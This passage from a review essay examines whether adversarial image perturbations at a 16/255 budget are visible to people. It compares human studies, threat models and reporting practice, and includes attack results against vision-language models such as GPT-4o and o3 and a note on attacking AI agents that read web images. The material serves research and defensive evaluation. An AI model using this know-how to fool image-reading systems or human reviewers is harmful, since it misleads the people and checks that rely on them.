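The largest study, *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), tested 20 attacks on six sets of pictures, including photographs, road signs and digits. It collected 1,526 responses with 30,369 judgements, mostly from computer science students. Some of the attacks paste a visible patch onto the picture or apply a colour filter. For attacks with a pixel budget, the default was 8/255, so the study does not measure visibility at 16/255.

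Liu and colleagues ran three experiments that differed in what viewers had for comparison. The table gives averages over all the attacks, with d′ calculated from the two rates. The d′ values are rough because they pool very different attacks and pictures.

| Available for comparison | Altered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.3 |
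| Three clean pictures from the same set | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |

Viewers who had no clean examples for comparison flagged more altered pictures than viewers who had three. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that people who don't know the pictures are more likely to miss attacks. But the viewers without examples also wrongly flagged clean pictures nearly twice as often. They were more inclined to call any picture altered, and their lower d′ shows that they were slightly worse at telling altered pictures from clean ones.

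The most relevant attacks here, including FGSM, BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM, mislead a model by spreading faint noise over the whole picture. Viewers noticed attacks of this kind 62.0% of the time when the altered picture was shown beside the original, and 49.4% of the time when it was shown with three clean examples. Those averages include Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that works. Viewers noticed it in only 23.3% of side-by-side comparisons, so the other attacks must have averaged more than 62%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a budget of 8 over the whole picture is too large to go unnoticed.

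Viewers noticed one of the colour-filter attacks 98.6% of the time when they saw the filtered photograph beside the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time without the original. A filtered photograph looks normal on its own, much as a slightly brightened one does.

Noise was also harder to see on detailed photographs than on digits with a plain background. Viewers flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean ImageNet photographs in every experiment, but when they had no examples to compare, they flagged 48.8% of the clean pictures in a set of digits over coloured textures. The digits and road signs were only 32 pixels wide, and Liu and colleagues enlarged them four times, which makes pixel-sized noise coarser and easier to see.

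Viewers spent a median of 91 seconds on 20 pairs and 66 seconds on 20 single pictures with clean examples, which is less than five seconds per judgement. People with more time might do better.

### Majority votes on faces

*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) tested four attacks that repeatedly query a face-recognition system and adjust the picture based on its outputs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each saw one example of an unaltered face and one of a face with a very large perturbation, then judged ten faces as altered, unaltered or impossible to tell. Eleven workers judged each face, and the study used the majority answer.

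| Attack, at a nominal budget of 16 | Majority answers that were correct | Average l2 norm of the change |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 64% | 5.4 |
| Bandits | 60% | 5.8 |
| SimBA | 55% | 4.4 |
| Square | 95% | 11.6 |

Square Attack uses the whole budget on every picture, while some other attacks stop once they succeed. Its changes were about twice as large under the l2 norm, and workers spotted them far more often. At a nominal budget of 16/255, detection can therefore range from nearly perfect to close to guessing, depending on how much of the budget the attack uses and in what pattern.

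The percentages are not comparable with the share of individuals who were right, because a majority vote can be right more often than the individual voters. If 11 people choose independently between two answers and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 63% of the time. The NES result could therefore come from workers who were each only slightly better than chance. The published accuracies also combine altered and unaltered faces, so they do not give separate hit and false-alarm rates.

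There are two further reasons for caution. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues describe the budget as a limit on the perturbation's norm but do not clearly say which norm, so their 16 may not mean 16 levels per colour value. It is also unclear how closely the workers were paying attention. The majority was right about only 82% of faces even for NES at a budget of 50, the size of the obvious example they had just seen. For Square Attack, accuracy fell from 71% to 60% when the budget rose from 12 to 14, then jumped to 95% at 16.

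Liu and colleagues had also tried Mechanical Turk, with 200 questionnaires that included pairs of identical pictures and pairs of completely different ones as a check. Workers called both kinds "different" about half the time, so the researchers abandoned that part of the study. Random answers would make visible changes seem harder to see than they are, although this trial does not show that the workers in the face study were careless.

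### Six experts and a printed ballot

Kamal and colleagues needed a perturbation budget that would not make voters suspicious of altered ballots. They printed the bubbles that voters fill in, as greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels, with perturbations of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 255 levels. Six US election-security experts then chose a level they considered undetectable for each attack and each of four ballot-reading models. The table shows how many experts chose each budget for the l-infinity attack.

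| Model under attack | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SVM | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Kamal and colleagues adopted 16/255 as imperceptible for all four models. They describe the procedure as majority voting, but 16 was only the most common choice, with 10 of the 24 votes. Nine votes were for a lower budget. For CaiT, all six experts chose 4 or 8, so 16 was above every expert's limit.

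The difference between the models probably comes from the pattern of the noise. CaiT processes an image in squares of five by five pixels, and Kamal and colleagues describe square patterns in its perturbations that become more prominent as the budget rises. Blocks of that size are coarser than pixel-sized noise and so easier to see.

The experts judged which levels were acceptable and were not asked to tell altered bubbles from clean ones, so the study gives no hit rate, false-alarm rate or d′. The result also does not carry over to screens. After printing and scanning, the perturbations differed from the digital versions by a typical 0.062 on the 0–1 scale, or about 16/255, which is about as large as the entire budget. The 16/255 figure therefore describes the digital file better than the printed image.

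### Why the results differ

The table compares the main results at budgets of 8 and 16. For the ballot study, each budget's figure includes votes for that budget and any higher one, on the assumption that each expert chose the highest level they considered undetectable.

| Study | Pictures | Task | Budget of 8 | Budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Photographs | Label single pictures | 27% hits, 7% false alarms | 42% hits, 2% false alarms |
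| Xu and colleagues | Portraits | Find the altered picture in a pair, or say "same" | 61% correct | 88% correct |
| Liu and colleagues, noise attacks | Photographs, signs, digits | Flag single pictures, with clean examples | 49% hits, 12% false alarms | Not tested |
| Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues | Faces | Majority vote on single pictures | Not tested | 55% to 95% correct |
| Kamal and colleagues | Printed ballot bubbles | Choose an undetectable level | 21 of 24 votes | 15 of 24 votes |

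The difference in tasks explains most of the apparent conflict between 42% and 88%. Zhao and colleagues' rates give a d′ of 1.85, which corresponds to 90% correct in a choice between two pictures, close to the 88% that Xu and colleagues measured. At a budget of 8, the corresponding figures are 73% and 61%, and the option to answer "same" may have lowered the second. The perturbations in the two studies may still differ in visibility, because Xu and colleagues' volunteers had the original in front of them, which should have made the task easier.

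Liu and colleagues' results for noise attacks also fit. When viewers had three clean examples for comparison, their hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 1.1, compared with 0.88 for M-Attack-V2 at the same budget. A reader who compared the raw rates might conclude that viewers spotted Liu and colleagues' attacks nearly twice as often.

Picture type probably explains some of the remaining difference. Portraits contain smooth skin, and Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues found that attacks tended to be more visible on faces with large areas of skin and bright lighting. Zhao and colleagues used more varied photographs, many with texture that can hide noise.

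The pattern of the attack matters at least as much. SSA-CWA and AnyAttack used similar amounts of the same budget, but participants selected the two attacks' pictures at very different rates. The difference was even larger in *IAP*, where participants correctly identified the altered picture in 94.5% of pairs for an older patch attack and 4.2% for the paper's own attack.

Display is the least studied factor. Kamal and colleagues showed pictures on paper, and the other studies used screens. No study showed the same pictures to the same people on both, or on both a phone and a large monitor, so the effect of the display can't be separated from the effects of the picture, the attack and the task.

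### Which differences the studies can separate

The evidence is strongest for comparisons within one study. Detection clearly rises between budgets of 8 and 16 in both Zhao and colleagues' photographs and Xu and colleagues' portraits. Xu and colleagues' results also differ between budgets of 4 and 8. Each of their percentages is based on 780 judgements, so sampling error is only a few percentage points. It is somewhat larger than it would be with 780 separate people, because each volunteer judged 30 pairs.

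Attacks with the same budget sometimes differ measurably. In the face-recognition study, accuracy for Square Attack was clearly different from accuracy for NES, Bandits and SimBA. But if each accuracy figure is based on 100 faces, its margin of error is about 10 percentage points, too large to rank those three at a budget of 16.

Below 8, the results are less clear. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people notice that a picture has been altered. Participants almost always missed the smallest changes but detected those at 4 and 8 with some consistency. This agrees with Sen and colleagues' threshold of 4 levels for FGSM noise on their panda photograph. It casts further doubt on the claim that a change of 4 is invisible, but it does not give a single threshold for all pictures.

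None of the studies shows that a picture attacked at a budget of 16/255 is indistinguishable from the original. Showing this would require a score close to guessing and enough judgements to rule out a small effect. If viewers choose between two pictures 100 times and are right 50 times, their true accuracy could still be as high as about 60%, which is a d′ of 0.36. With 780 independent judgements and the same 50% score, the upper limit falls to about 53.5%, or a d′ of 0.12. The result would still apply only to the pictures, attack and display tested.

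These studies also did not measure how often people would notice the changes in everyday use. A person scrolling past a photograph has not been told to look for noise and has no reason to expect that half of the pictures are altered, so they would probably notice the changes less often than the participants did.

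## Whether an attack needs to be invisible

People who look for changes at a budget of 16/255 often find them. But often nobody looks for them, and some attackers have no reason to stay close to an original picture.

### What attackers have to preserve

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) classified people who attack real systems by whether they must start from a particular input and by what the finished input must preserve. The table lists the five classes from the tightest limits to the loosest.

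| Class | Starting input | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | People cannot tell the result from the original | No convincing case |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The result still shows the same thing | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | The input looks genuine to people | Getting a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera and guards |
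| Content-constrained input | Free choice | The input carries a certain content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Free choice | The system makes the error | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

An attack with a budget of 16 fits the first class best, because the attacker receives a picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that assume an attacker with this kind of budget, but could not find a real product or service where an attacker needed the change to be indistinguishable.

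A less visible change often helps an attacker, who can deny the attack more easily and may be able to use it for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from another picture. People who watch a pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed, so they put up with obvious cropping.

Gilmer and colleagues also examined the threats that papers on small perturbations usually mention. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. A driver who subtly alters a number plate to fool a traffic camera gains little if a person reviews the photograph. A bank teller who looks at a subtly altered cheque sees the true amount and reverses the payment. With the plate and the cheque, the subtlety of the change hurts the attacker, because a person can still read the true content.

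An attacker may not need to change an image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. If a classifier misclassifies 5% of ordinary images, this takes 20 attempts on average. Many defences against small perturbations raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier.

A forum post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, summarises these arguments and speculates, without offering evidence, about why such attacks are popular among researchers. It suggests that they are easy to study, because one short equation defines them and they require little knowledge of the system under attack. It also suggests that the results are funny, because a tiny change produces an absurd mistake.

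Research on network security also gives some reason for doubt. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), a group of academic and industry researchers could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point about attacks on network intrusion detection. This is weak evidence about images, because an attacker can set the colour values of an image file freely, while network traffic has to obey strict rules. The attacker can also compute gradients on surrogate models. A successful attack that nobody noticed would also leave little evidence.

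### What a fixed budget is good for

Researchers have good reasons to study bounded attacks even if few real attackers face such limits. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend the use of norm bounds, though they call them "highly limited" as a model of real threats.

A fixed budget makes a claim testable. If developers state that their model is right on 60% of test images under every change of up to 8 levels, anyone can refute them by finding changes within that limit that make the model wrong on more than 40% of the images. Nobody can refute the claim that a model "resists realistic attackers" until someone defines those attackers. The slides *Advice on performing adversarial example defense evaluations* (2018) describe the same trade-off in defining adversarial examples. They call "inputs specifically crafted to fool a neural network" the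 correct definition but hard to formalise, and the definition by distance easy to formalise but incomplete. Carlini, whose paper with Wagner helped make norm limits standard, later titled a section of a reflection on that work "Constrained attacks are (still) interesting".

However, the test covers only changes within the per-pixel limit. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues by changing background pixels as much as they liked and leaving the digit alone. The model's accuracy fell to zero, although people could still read the digits. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle, which requires no gradients, caused an error after a median of six attempts. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm limits as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to other attacks. The best solutions instead trained models directly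 on attacks within the limit, and the resistance did not carry over.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, disagreed with his colleagues about the test set attack. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. FGSM goes straight to one point in the box, and an undefended model is very likely to be wrong there. How much ordinary accuracy to give up for a defence then depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose that a defence costs c percentage points on ordinary images and gains g points on attacked ones. If a share p of the images comes from attackers, the defence pays off when

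p·g > (1 − p)·c, or p > c/(c + g)

In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. This threshold implies that the defence gained about 13 points under attack for each point it lost without an attack.

Bounded attacks also reveal weaknesses that random testing misses. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while an attack searches for it directly. If people still see a dog after the attack and the model classifies it as a cat, the model must depend on features that people hardly use. Experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues found that such perturbations do influence people slightly. The argument holds even if people see some grain, as long as they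 still recognise the dog.

A model that fails on a small set of changes also fails on any larger set that contains it. If changes within the 16/255 budget can fool a model on 40% of images, an attacker who may use any change that preserves the content can fool it on at least 40%. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a model that fails under a norm limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

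This conclusion holds only if the real attacker can make every change in the box and can find the ones that fool the model. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't set each colour value in the camera's image, and someone without the model's gradients may never find the right perturbation. The converse does not hold, because a model that resists every change in the box may still fail on changes outside it.

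None of these arguments depends on the changes being imperceptible. A fixed budget is equally precise whether or not people can see the changes, and the other two arguments depend only on people still recognising the picture.

### Pictures that only software reads

Kurakin and colleagues describe a spammer who alters an image file so that a social network's spam detector accepts it. Users will see the picture, but they only need to read the advertisement, so some visible grain matters little to the spammer. If an AI agent reads pictures from websites and no person looks at them, the attacker does not even need to preserve the content for a human reader.

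No person looks at the pictures in a fully automated system, so a change of any size goes unnoticed, and 16/255 is not a sensible limit on what an attacker might do. The success rate at 16/255 is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. The system's developer should also test larger changes, pictures an attacker makes from scratch, and ordinary pictures the model gets wrong.

### A person who checks the picture before acting

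Suppose a model reads photographs of damaged cars and recommends insurance payments, and a clerk looks at each photograph before approving the payment. The clerk could check whether the model's description fits the photograph or whether the photograph shows signs of tampering.

A clerk who compares the picture with the model's description can catch the attack without seeing the perturbation, for example when the photograph shows a scratched door but the model describes a wreck. Zhao and colleagues attacked chest X-rays at a budget of 16/255 and made GPT-4o's description match an unrelated target picture 97% of the time. Anyone who looked at the X-ray and the description together would see the mismatch.

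If the clerk trusts the model's description and looks only for tampering, the attacker needs a change that the clerk cannot detect or will dismiss as camera noise. If the original is on file, the altered picture has to be indistinguishable from it. A larger budget fools the model more often but also makes the change easier to spot. The table uses results from Zhao and colleagues to estimate how often M-Attack-V2 would both fool the model and pass a viewer looking for perturbations. Each estimate is the success rate in their comparison of budgets multiplied by the share of altered pictures that viewers failed to flag, which was 72.6% at a budget of 8 and 58% at 16.

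| Target | Budget of 8 | Budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% | 55% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71% | 58% |

On these estimates, an attacker who doubles the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 gains little or nothing on most models and loses 13 points on Grok 4.7. The calculation assumes that perturbations that fool the model are no easier to see than those that don't. It also favours the larger budget, because viewers flagged clean pictures more readily in the 8/255 test than in the 16/255 test. If they had been equally strict in both, more of the pictures at 8/255 would have passed.

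An attacker who has to get several pictures past the clerk is less likely to succeed. If each altered picture has a 58% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that five in a row pass is about 7%.

A budget of 16 is therefore not a natural limit here either. An organisation that relies on human checks could find a suitable limit by testing its own staff with the pictures and screens they normally use.

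### Artists and photographers who protect their own work

Some people add perturbations to their own pictures. For example, artists use Glaze to change their artwork so that an image generator trained on it does not learn to copy their style. These users have a stronger reason than most attackers to keep the change small, because they start with a particular picture and want it to look the same.

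An artist can compare the altered image with the original side by side, so the relevant meaning of "imperceptible" is "indistinguishable". But artists may accept a change they can see. *Glaze* (2023) surveyed 1,156 artists about the tool it introduces. Over 92% found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art, and over 88% wanted to use the tool. The survey did not measure whether the artists could find the changes.

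The loss of quality depends on the artwork. According to *GLEAN* (2024), people see Glaze's changes most easily in areas of flat, similar colours, where they look like ripples. The changes may therefore harm a cartoon more than a painting in thick oils. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that Glaze 2.0 made more visible changes across the whole picture, but did not protect better against copiers who process the pictures before training.

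Xu and colleagues measured this trade-off for portraits. They trained an image generator on protected portraits and scored its output, where a higher score meant worse pictures and so stronger protection. The score was 21.3 without protection, 29.1 at a budget of 4, 37.7 at 8 and 46.1 at 16. A budget of 4 raised the score about a third as much as a budget of 16 did, and a budget of 8 about two thirds as much. Earlier protection methods had used budgets of up to 32, but Xu and colleagues chose 4 for their main experiments because people can easily see the noise at larger budgets.

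Their own viewers found the altered portrait in 88% of pairs at a budget of 16/255, which supports that concern. This budget is too high as a default for portraits if the photographer wants the picture to look untouched. The photographer may still choose it for a picture that needs strong protection, after looking at the result.

### Changes that software can find

A program can find changes that people miss. If the original is stored in a lossless format, subtracting one image from the other reveals even a change of one level. Without the original, a detector can look for statistical traces of the attack. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) tested a detector on artwork with protective noise. The detector flagged 50.0% of pictures protected with Glaze, 93.8% of those protected with Nightshade, a related tool, and all of those protected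 with both. These hit rates do not measure how often the detector would flag unprotected pictures.

Detection depends on whether the attacker or the defender chooses a method first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker settles on a method before the defender builds the detector, the defender can collect examples and learn what they have in common. Kurakin and colleagues write that detection works as long as the attacker is unaware of the detector or the attack is too weak. Otherwise the attacker can include the detector in the attack and search for an image that fools both it and the classifier. This search does not take human vision into account, so the perturbation may be as visible to people as before, or more visible.

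An attack can also succeed when the model detects something odd. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on OpenAI's o3, a model that can reason about a picture and zoom in on parts of it before answering. The attack succeeded in 98% of cases. In some of them, o3's response mentioned suspicious artefacts but still gave a description that matched the attacker's target. In one example, o3 marked the centre of the picture as uncertain and inspected it more closely, but its final answer was still close to the target. A system needs both the ability to detect a suspicious picture and a rule for handling it, such as sending it to a person.

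### What a paper should report before using the word

Carlini and colleagues wrote their advice for researchers who test defences, and they did not set rules for the word "imperceptible". Most of it carries over, however. They ask researchers to state a precise threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities), to justify any norm limit, to show results over a range of budgets and to report all the attack's settings. Applied to a claim about human vision, this means that a paper should state:

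1. **Who looks and for what.** The viewer may or may not have the original, know about possible tampering or have a reason to check. Without this information, no experiment could contradict the claim.
2. **Why the budget has its value.** Earlier papers' use of 16 is not evidence that people can't see the change.
3. **What the attack did to the pictures.** The number and size of the steps, the starting point, the image dimensions and the average change all matter, because attacks with the same budget can look very different.
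4. **How people viewed the pictures.** This includes the display, the viewing distance, the time limit, the possibility of zooming in and the exact question.
5. **How well viewers did.** The paper needs hit and false-alarm rates or a forced choice between two pictures, together with the score expected from guessing, the number of viewers and the margin of error.
6. **Success and visibility at the same budgets.** An attack that succeeds at 16 and is hard to see at 4 has not been shown to do both at once.
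7. **Results for individual pictures.** A low average can hide a few pictures in which everyone sees the change.

Carlini and colleagues also urge researchers to release their code and models, since a written description rarely covers every detail. For claims about visibility, publishing the original and altered images without lossy compression would help just as much, since readers could compare them directly.

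A paper without a viewer study can still report the budget and computed scores. Eddoubi and colleagues do this without calling their perturbations imperceptible. Zhao and colleagues call such attacks imperceptible in their introduction, but in their list of limitations they explain more precisely that they controlled imperceptibility with an l-infinity budget, checked it with a small human study, and included no perceptual constraint in the attack itself.

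A claim that follows this advice would be narrower than usual. Here is a hypothetical example: "At a budget of 4/255, 40 people compared altered portraits with the originals on desktop monitors, without zooming in. They picked the altered portrait in 51% of 1,200 pairs, where guessing would give 50%."
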